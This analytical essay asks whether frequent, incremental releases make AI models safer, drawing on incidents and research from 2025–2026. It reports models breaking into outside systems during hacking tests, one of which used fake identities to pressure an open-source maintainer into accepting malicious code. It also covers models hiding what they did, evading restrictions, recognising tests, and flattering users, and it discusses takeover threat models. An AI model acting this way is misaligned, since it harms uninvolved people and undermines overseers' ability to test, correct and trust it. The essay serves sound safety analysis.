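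OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before launch, although its published rules for model behaviour discourage it. Some expert testers said the new model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against good test scores and a favourable trial and chose to release the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

### When users like the fault

The GPT-4o trial shows the clearest difference from ordinary software. OpenAI first gave the update to a small number of users, as DORA's advice would suggest, and they seemed to like it. Trial users notice a crash and complain, but many people like being flattered, so the flattery raised the scores that should have revealed it as a fault.

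Training made this worse because OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Users' approval therefore helped to cause the fault and then helped the model pass its trial. More frequent trials with the same measure would probably have had the same result.

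Wider use revealed the problem within three days, which supports the argument that some behaviour comes to light only after release. But it also exposed a very large number of people to the problem. OpenAI reported in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a 1% trial would include 5 million people. OpenAI later proposed an optional early phase in which volunteers would give direct comments, which might reveal a fault that raises ratings.

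Companies also see only part of what happens after release. Barnes calls users' ratings and social media posts a very partial glimpse of their experience, because conversations can be long and people use a chatbot for almost anything. An app sends an error report when it crashes, but a user may give a positive rating to a chatbot that encourages them to quit their job, so the rating would not reveal a problem.

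### Changes that training mixes together

The GPT-4o update would have been harder to split up than a software release. It combined new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. Each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they may have caused the model to flatter users. OpenAI could have trained and released a model for each addition. That would have taken more training runs, and it would have helped only if the company's tests could detect flattery.

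Training can also defeat a rollback, as one harmless fault shows. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces why the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI found the cause only after it had launched GPT-5.4 the following year. Training for an optional "Nerdy" personality had given high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of the mentions of goblins.

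OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. But mentions of goblins had already spread to responses without the personality, and OpenAI had reused examples written by its models as training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never offered the personality. For its coding product, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model to avoid mentioning goblins.

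Rolling back to a model from before GPT-5.1 would have removed the goblins, but also every improvement since. Few companies would accept that to fix a verbal tic, and a more serious habit might be just as widespread by the time somebody noticed it. Rollback is therefore most useful when a lab finds a behaviour fault before training the next model on the results.

Musk's comments on Grok raise a similar doubt about the July 2025 repair. In a 12 July post reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, Musk said he had spent several hours trying to correct Grok through its instructions, and he blamed "garbage" in the underlying model. His explanation is hard to reconcile with xAI's, which blamed a mistaken code update. They could both be partly right, since old instructions may have brought out a tendency already in the model. If so,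 the repair stopped the antisemitic output without removing the tendency behind it.

### Who bears the cost

Claude Code's users were in a good position to make Anthropic listen because they paid for the product, could tell that its work had got worse and could move to a competitor. The reasoning fault had probably also used up their allowances too quickly. Anthropic credited users' reports with helping it find the problems, and reset every subscriber's usage limits. The reset probably cost the company less than some customers lost from a month of poorer code.

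Grok's image editor often harmed people who weren't its customers. The New York Times (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million of them contained sexualised imagery of women. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) reports around 3 million sexualised images over a slightly longer period, with 23,000 likely to show minors.

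This failure was easy to see because the images were public, and xAI could restrict the feature. It first did so on 9 January by limiting the editor to paying users, according to *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*. At 3 million images in 11 days, each hour of delay added more than 11,000 images on average. A faster response would have prevented most of the harm, as we would expect from the software argument, but no response could have recalled the images already made. According to the OECD's account, restrictions came only after widespread harm and public outcry. Governments had to use investigations and bans to apply much of the pressure that normally comes from customers.

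Delivery measures might not have captured the episode, since the editor did what users asked and the service kept running. They might also not capture harm to a product's own users when the software runs smoothly. In July 2026, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol deleted people's files and whole databases without their consent. Rolling back a model does not restore deleted files.

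Experience doesn't automatically make the next release safer either. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes four incidents, the last of which was Grok's antisemitic posts. Days before those posts, xAI had changed Grok's published instructions to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

OpenAI's record is more encouraging. In its 2025 account of GPT-4o, the company admitted that it had used its tests for deception and similar faults mainly to track progress, and promised to let such problems block a release. In September 2026 it did so with GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision confirmed in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes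 continued with a task without asking permission. This would count as a success by DORA's measures, because the fault never reached production. OpenAI may have learned from GPT-4o, but it also has more reason to worry about deception in a model that acts on people's computers.

OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 had immediate drawbacks for the company. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and that the decision came just before OpenAI's annual developer event. Releasing the model could have harmed even people who never used it. Jackson argues that a private company should not decide alone whether to release such a model, because its rivals have strong incentives to release whatever they have while it waits.

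## When the danger is what the model can do

Capability risk can be greatest when a release works well. Suppose a new model gives any user accurate, expert help with a weapon. A bug that made it crash halfway through its answers would raise the change failure rate but make the model less dangerous.

The Chinese developer Z.ai came close to this case with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run privately. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by SaferAI, a nonprofit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses. It was only a few months behind leading American models on such work. A model that answers every request needs no rollback, so these results would not count against its release in DORA's measures.

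A lab could count harmful answers as failures. If a user gets help that the model was meant to refuse, the safeguard has a defect that engineers can repair. But the repair leaves the ability in the weights, and the lab can count only the cases it notices. Averaging also hides the danger. If a lab makes 10,000 deployments a year and one of them gives strangers a dangerous ability, its failure rate is 0.01%.

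Frequent release works well for software teams that can detect failures quickly, undo them and limit the harm, and that bear the consequences themselves. With capability risk, all of these conditions can fail.

### Harm that takes months to find

A person who gets a model's help with an attack has no reason to report it, so a lab can't rely on complaints as it would after an outage. Labs can also miss what their own models do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet.

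One of the four cases occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released that model in February and found the incident in August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. The wider search found no other case as serious. If a web team that deploys four times a day took that long to find a fault, it would have more than 800 later changes to search through.

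The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident but noticed it within days. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. To measure the models' full ability, the institute had given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

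In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI contained the incident about an hour after discovering it, which would be a fast recovery by DORA's standards. But the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. General security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers afterwards. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Its safety procedures fell behind because the models had become more capable, regardless of how often anyone released updates.

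The institute then paused its riskiest hacking tests. It resumed most of its testing only around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The incident, which capable models had caused, reduced the institute's capacity to examine such models for about two months.

### Models that suspect a test

If harm is hard to see after release, a lab needs to find the danger beforehand. But tests become less reliable when a model suspects that it is being tested. AISI gave a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in such an evaluation (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence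 & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is lower, at 43% of the transcripts in its automated audit, because the company counts only cases where internal signs of test awareness were linked to something the model chose to do. The figures for three earlier models were 32%, 35% and 36%. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

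An invented example shows why the missing estimate matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it classifies as real and in none that it classifies as tests. If it classifies 96% of evaluation cases as tests, it will misbehave in only 0.4% of them. A lab that relied on this result would underestimate the 10% rate by a factor of 25.

A test could also overstate how badly a model behaves in ordinary use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed AISI's July incident in simulated copies of the test. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and its reasons for thinking so were invalid. A model that attacks because it believes no real person will suffer might behave better in ordinary use than in the test.

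That belief does not fully explain the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. AISI (2026) reported that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. The investigators found similar results in models from other companies, and they advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model seems to think the setting is fake.

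Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater test awareness explains the improvement. The disagreement matters to the argument that rapid iteration makes models safer, because a model that recognizes a test may pass it without being safer. Ordinary software doesn't change its behavior when it is tested, so passing a test that the previous version failed is normally good evidence of a repair.

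### Models that nobody can recall

A lab that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can withdraw the model, ban a user or tighten a filter. It permanently gives up these options when it publishes the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that open weights have benefits, including privacy, lower cost and some kinds of safety research. But users can strip out the safeguards, copy the model and run it where nobody can monitor its use. For models with dangerous abilities, AISI therefore calls open release "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

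Theft of the weights would have the same effect. Anyone who has learned a dangerous technique from a model will also still know it after the lab shuts the model down.

A lab can't stop an ability from spreading by holding back its own model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model able to build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic did not release it generally, but gave trusted defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find flaws before attackers had similar tools.

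In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI likewise found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two earlier open-weight models. Anthropic could still have withdrawn Mythos Preview at any time, but doing so would not have affected the copies of GLM-5.3.

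### How long defenders have

The adaptation window is the time defenders have between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it becomes widely available. The lag between the best closed and open-weight models roughly measures this window. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates the lag for hacking from an index of cyber benchmarks. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates a shorter lag from general benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes another general estimate from earlier in the year.

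| Estimate | Abilities compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

The general estimates are shorter than most of the hacking ones, so defenders of computer systems may have somewhat more time than the headline gap suggests. GLM-5.3 was released in August, and Barry's estimate of six to seven months would put it level with models from January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. So although GLM-5.3 could build the same kind of attack, it had probably not fully caught up with Mythos Preview.

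AISI has measured such a lag. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also warns that these results don't show how soon open models will match the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

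A reasonable planning window for hacking is therefore four to seven months, or less if the cyber lag shrinks towards Raschka's estimate of the general lag. Organisations without early access to the closed model have less time to use it to defend themselves. The number of updates a lab ships in those months doesn't change the window unless some of them help defenders.

### More flaws found than fixed

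Project Glasswing shows how much work defenders have to fit into that time. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had reported 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, of which it had listed 7,349 in a public register. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives a breakdown by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck:

| Status in the register | Number |
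|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Confirmed but not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

The gap grew between early September and early November, when Anthropic added 11,813 findings and recorded only 15 more fixes, as VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out. The magazine that published Poireault's article reported in October that, according to Moody's, flaws that attackers already exploit typically take three months to patch. That is as long as Raschka's whole lag and about half of Barry's.

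Human review is the bottleneck here, as it was when AI coding tools filled review queues. Anthropic said in October that it had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws and manually reviewed only about 6,000. Many reports also waste maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 25 by early November. Nineteen were not security flaws, and the other six were minor.

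AI can't yet take over the repairs without supervision. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complex flaws. The models often fixed only part of the flaw, or added code that passed the tests without fixing the root cause. Some patches also changed how the program behaved. Six difficult flaws can't represent all repair work, but an organisation that automated its patching to keep up with the backlog could introduce new faults.

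The register probably makes the defenders' position look worse than it is. It covers only open-source software, so it leaves out the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes. Some of the 4,866 reports will also turn out to be false alarms, as curl's did.

There is also good evidence that attackers have so far made little use of these flaws. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. In November 2026, the French technology site Clubic reported that AI had helped to more than double the number of recorded flaws, but that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4% (*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*).

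Even if the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays steady, the number can grow, just as failures can increase while the change failure rate stays low. At 1.4%, attackers exploit about 700 of 50,000 flaws and about 1,400 of 100,000, so defenders have twice as many exploited flaws to deal with. Still, anyone who expected AI to make a much larger fraction of flaws useful to attackers has to explain why that had not happened by November, three months after GLM-5.3's release.

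### Thresholds set before anything fails

Staged release gives little protection against a model's dangerous ability, because a single attacker among the first 1% of users could harm any number of people outside that group.

Labs therefore set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they commit to stronger protection. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two months later OpenAI applied its safeguards for high biological and chemical capability to ChatGPT agent, a model that could carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI did so without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies acted before anything had gone wrong, because they were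 unsure what their models could do, whereas a software team can act on its change failure rate only after a change has failed.

In 2026 both companies also restricted access to their models' hacking abilities. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only and gives the general public a related model, Fable 5, with built-in misuse filters.

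Relying on thresholds means putting a lot of trust in the company that sets them, which can change them and also profits from the release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had updated its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons since its previous report. The new threshold may be better, but a record of which releases passed doesn't show whether a lab became safer or changed its standard.

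One lab's restrictions also become less effective as other labs catch up. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) discusses a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. Uren interprets the warning to mean that the agencies believe powerful hacking abilities can no longer be kept out of malicious hands. If so, the restrictions on Mythos Preview gave defenders time, and their value depends on how much the defenders fixed in that time.

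Defense is probably harder in biology than in software. A company can send a software patch to millions of computers within hours, but a vaccine or drug against a new pathogen takes far longer to develop, test and distribute. A window of several months is barely enough for software and could be almost useless in biology. AISI says its estimates cover only hacking and don't support conclusions about other abilities, but SaferAI's evaluation suggests that open-weight models are only a few months behind in biology too.

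In most of these cases, the harm would fall on people who have no dealings with the lab. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had not agreed to take part in AISI's test, and Stenberg spent time on false alarms from Anthropic's models. If an attacker uses GLM-5.3 to steal someone's passwords, the victim can't pressure the developer by cancelling a subscription, as Claude Code users can.

### Exposure before release

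Delaying a release keeps a model away from the public, but the lab's staff and its own AI agents may already be using it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face during testing also compromised accounts on four other online services, according to TechSpot. Anthropic's four break-ins and AISI's incident also happened in tests. Testers commonly switch off misuse filters to measure what a model can do, so a model may have fewer restraints in a test than in any public product.

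AISI concluded that harm may come from capable agents in internal research or other privileged settings, as well as from people who misuse public models. Anthropic's risk report covers some unreleased models and describes a review before internal deployment. It rates catastrophic harm from misaligned models as less likely in external use than in internal use. It lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may recognize when they are being tested more often than the company believes.

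Infrequent releases therefore don't mean low exposure. A lab could release nothing for a year while thousands of copies of a stronger model write its code and run its experiments. Counting internal runs in the failure rate would hardly help, because serious incidents can be a tiny share of runs. Anthropic's four incidents among 481 million transcripts were fewer than one in 100 million, but all four were intrusions into other organisations' systems.

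### Where fast updates still help

Much of the protection against a model's dangerous abilities is ordinary software, and frequent updates improve it as they would any other service. The clearest example is misuse filters, which run on the lab's servers. Engineers can change one rule at a time and reverse a change that blocks legitimate users. If a tester finds a way past a filter, a lab that can deploy a repair the same day is safer than one that has to wait for a monthly release.

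Suppose 20 people a day use a newly discovered bypass. A lab that closes it in one day allows 20 uses, while a lab that takes 30 days allows 600. If each use produces a slightly better scam email, the faster lab prevents 97% of the harm that the slower lab allows. If a single use could help someone start an epidemic, even 20 would be far too many, and the lab would need protection that did not depend on noticing the bypass first. Fast fixes also offer no protection once the weights are public, because the lab no longer controls the model.

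Fast updates also help the people who defend other software. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the "patch gap", the time between a developer publishing a security fix and users receiving it. Using fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six recent releases of the browser for about $1,000 each. An attacker who did the same could steal users' passwords just by getting them to load a web page.

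Every day that Mozilla cuts from the patch gap leaves attackers less time to exploit the fix. The relevant measure is change lead time, and Mozilla's 2011 switch to more frequent releases showed that they don't necessarily shorten it. The Firefox experiment is a strong argument for browser makers to ship security fixes faster, but it gives AI labs no reason to release more capable models sooner.

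## Whether smaller and faster capability steps are safer

OpenAI has made the best case for applying the software lesson to capabilities as well as products. Its policy of "iterative deployment" means releasing steadily stronger models and learning from each before building the next. OpenAI hopes that people will meet each new danger while it is still small enough to deal with.

### What OpenAI expects to learn from release

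In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman argued for a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans. He wrote that this would give the public and policymakers time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write rules "while the stakes are relatively low". It would also give developers the experience they needed to correct expert predictions about AI, most of which he said had been wrong.

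Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* went further. The company had once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden break, and on that view it made sense to treat early systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did when it first held back GPT-2. It now expected a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. In such a world, it concluded, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought the statement subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

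OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the policy seems to have worked. During limited internal use, a model designed to work alone for very long periods kept looking for ways round restrictions that earlier models had accepted, which OpenAI's tests had not predicted. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. The company then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no further serious circumvention.

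This is good evidence that use reveals faults that tests miss. But the users were OpenAI's own staff, so the company learned this without a public release, and it learned by stopping. It also couldn't undo everything, because the model had published one result outside the company against its instructions, and other people had built on it before OpenAI withdrew it. The published result was a harmless improvement to a method for training small models.

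OpenAI's statements defend gradual change rather than fast change. In 2023 Altman wrote that a slower takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it) is easier to make safe. He also wanted safety to progress faster relative to capabilities, and thought leading labs might eventually have to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models.

### Batch size as a model of capability steps

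A small model makes the comparison with software batches more exact. Suppose AI developers are going to make a total capability gain S, and they split it into n equal steps. Each step carries a fixed risk c, plus a risk that grows with the size of the step:

- Total risk = n × (c + k × (S ÷ n)^q)

k sets the overall level of risk, and q sets how sharply risk rises with step size. Doubling the step size doubles the risk if q is 1 and quadruples it if q is 2. The table uses S = 1 and k = 0.04.

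| Number of steps | q = 1, no fixed risk | q = 2, no fixed risk | q = 2, fixed risk of 0.5% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| 4 | 4% | 1% | 3% |
| 8 | 4% | 0.5% | 4.5% |

With q = 2 and no fixed risk, taking four steps instead of one cuts the total risk from 4% to 1%. With q = 1, the total stays the same. A fixed risk of 0.5% per step adds two percentage points to the total risk of the four-step plan, and at eight steps it cancels the whole benefit of taking smaller steps. A fixed risk could come from anything a lab has to get right each time, such as setting up safeguards for a new model.

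For some dangers, q may be above 1, because a large jump can bring several new abilities that may combine in untested ways, and it gives defenders more to respond to at once. But for a danger that begins at a particular level of ability, the size of the steps may hardly matter. If a model becomes able to guide a novice through making a weapon at some level, one of the steps will cross that level, however small the steps are. Smaller steps would help in that case only if somebody noticed how close the previous model had come to that level.

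The model does not account for how long steps take, so four steps have the same total risk whether they take one year or ten. The argument therefore supports smaller steps but not a faster pace of capability gains. If a lab doubles its yearly gain to S = 2 and keeps its steps the same size, it takes eight steps instead of four, and its risk for the year doubles from 1% to 2% (with q = 2 and no fixed risk). If it makes the larger gain in four steps, the risk rises to 4%.

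### Time to learn between steps

The benefit of small steps also depends on learning from one before taking the next. Suppose a lab gains one unit of capability a year and needs six months to find and correct a model's problems. Its newest model will be half a unit ahead of the newest one it understands, whether it releases twice a year or every day. In the q = 2 model, daily release would appear to cut the risk to about 0.01%. But if we count only the steps the lab has learned from, there are two a year and the risk is 2%.

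The gap between what a lab has built and what it understands is how fast its capabilities advance multiplied by how long it takes to learn about them. A lab can shrink that gap by slowing down or learning faster, but not by splitting the same progress into more releases. Learning can realistically take several months. OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found out why its models kept mentioning goblins, and Anthropic took from January to August to discover that one of its models had broken into another organisation's systems.

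Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest phase of training. The delay lasts at least six weeks, from November to January, and is mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

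If a lab needs six months to understand a model, six weeks is about a quarter of the time it needs. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would require an international agreement because the American lead over China is much shorter. Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long the learning will take, and the case for small steps can't resolve that disagreement.

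### Progress that builds up during a delay

Slowing down may also be risky, because a delay can create an overhang, which is stored-up progress that can then arrive all at once. OpenAI came closest to arguing that speed is safe in a footnote to the 2023 statement, preserved in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a copy on the AI Alignment Forum. In it, Altman uses this idea and says that many at OpenAI think the safest combination is short timelines and a slow takeoff. Their reasoning is that if AGI comes early, there will be less spare computing hardware for it to exploit suddenly, and coordination between developers may be easier.

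One commenter on the forum wondered whether this rationalised what Altman wanted to do anyway. The commenter accepted that short timelines might help coordination, but only if developers used the time to coordinate. They thought ChatGPT's release had intensified the race instead.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) accepts that almost every way of slowing AI creates an overhang. If companies cap the strength of their models but keep doing research, they accumulate better training methods without using them. If they move computers from capability research to safety research, they can move them back. If they delay releases, stronger models pile up inside the company. Any of these could lead to a burst of progress when the limit ends, and unused methods could reach a competitor through theft or a leak.

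In the step model, suppose a lab that normally gains one unit of capability a month pauses for six months while its researchers keep making discoveries at the old rate. If it then takes all six units in one step, and q is 2, the jump is six times as risky as six monthly steps would have been. The pause would be worthwhile only if the lab learned enough to cut the risk of such a jump by more than five-sixths. But if the lab takes one unit a month after the pause, the steps are no larger than before, and it has had six extra months to prepare.

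Larsen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without this arithmetic. They argue that an overhang makes a delay harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and that developers could avoid this surge by lifting the limits gradually. This seems right, and it makes the overhang argument a reason to end a pause gradually. The argument is still a serious objection to a pause with a fixed end date, after which several rival labs would rush to use what they had stored up.

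The hardware version of the argument also looks weaker than it did in 2023. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. That is far fewer than outsiders had assumed, because better methods have contributed more than larger training runs. Mostly ideas, rather than hardware, would therefore accumulate during a delay today. Lorica (2026) makes this point in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* about a cap on pretraining, which would leave labs free to spend the time finding better ways to train.

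### Risk per year and risk per transition

Speed could reduce risk if the danger grows with time spent in a bad situation. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks, which accumulate for as long as the world stays in some condition, from step risks, which come from making a transition. If a dangerous period carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year, getting through it in 10 years instead of 20 cuts the total from 9.5% to 4.9%. But a faster transition does not necessarily reduce step risk in proportion, just as, in Bostrom's example, running through a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger.

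"Existential Risk and Growth", by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, models the hopeful half of this idea. In the model, technology makes people richer but at first also raises the yearly risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. Faster growth lowers the total risk in two ways. The world spends less time at each dangerous level of technology, and richer people gain less from extra consumption, so they will give up more of it to stay alive. With good policy, the yearly risk rises and then falls, and faster growth makes the safer period come sooner.

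*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the yearly risk in this model as:

- m = m̃ × C^ε × x^β

C is consumption, x is the share of output that society doesn't give up for safety, and m̃, ε and β are constants. If ε is 1 and β is 2, doubling consumption doubles the risk unless society gives up 29% of its output, which keeps the risk where it was because 0.71 squared is about 0.5.

The result therefore depends on a government or someone else making that sacrifice in time, and on the sacrifice working. It also depends on most of the yearly risk coming from the level of technology rather than from how fast it changes. Aschenbrenner and Trammell recognise that bad enough policy, or a large enough risk from the change itself, can reverse their conclusion.

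*The Economics of p(doom)* criticises the formula, which could take other forms, and considers what happens when AI runs the economy. If developers have fixed the AI's values before anyone realises that growth is increasing the risk, the AI may underestimate the danger and fail to limit it. The model also fits a race between labs poorly. Its society becomes more careful as it gets richer because it would suffer all the harm from a catastrophe, whereas a lab that slows down bears the burden of caution but shares the benefit with everyone, including its rivals.

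Both kinds of risk can be present at once. In this invented case, the world faces a background risk of 0.2% a year until it completes the transition to advanced AI, and the transition itself carries a risk of 5% divided by the number of years it takes.

| Length of transition | Background risk | Risk from haste | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2% | 5% | 5.2% |
| 5 years | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 10 years | 2% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
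| 20 years | 4% | 0.25% | 4.25% |

With these numbers, a one-year transition is too fast and a 20-year one is too slow. Another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the transition risk by more than 0.2 percentage points. People who think the transition is the main danger will think a delay can easily meet that threshold, while those who think AI will soon remove large background risks, or who also count the people who die waiting for new medicines, will set a higher one. DORA's surveys can't help resolve this disagreement, because software teams face nothing like the background risk.

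### When iteration fails

In the 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth accepts that building something, seeing what breaks and fixing it usually works. If this process works for advanced AI, people will probably solve the problems as they appear. Most of the danger is therefore in the cases where it fails, such as when capabilities jump before anyone can respond, or when a system hides its faults. Training on human approval can make hidden faults more common, because it rewards a model for looking good to its human judges.

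Further releases help little in those cases because they repeat a test that can't reveal the fault. GPT-4o's flattery passed its trial because users liked it. The model in OpenAI's 2026 case was easier to catch, partly because it openly described some of what it was doing. A model that concealed its reasons might have had a better record after the same limited deployment.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, examined a related problem in *On First Critical Tries in AI Alignment* (2024). A critical try is, roughly, a situation in which AI systems could take control from humans if they tried to. Developers can learn from many failures before that point, but only in models that could not have taken control. If the first models that could take control do try, there may be nobody left to learn from the failure.

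Defenders of iteration can reply that small steps make the last harmless model more like the first dangerous one. This is an advantage, but a small gain in ability could still change a model's behaviour if it turns an attempt from certain failure into likely success. Labs can also provoke failures in secure settings, as OpenAI proposed in 2025, instead of waiting for them to happen in use. People could also avoid a critical try altogether by not giving any AI system, or group of systems, enough power to take over.

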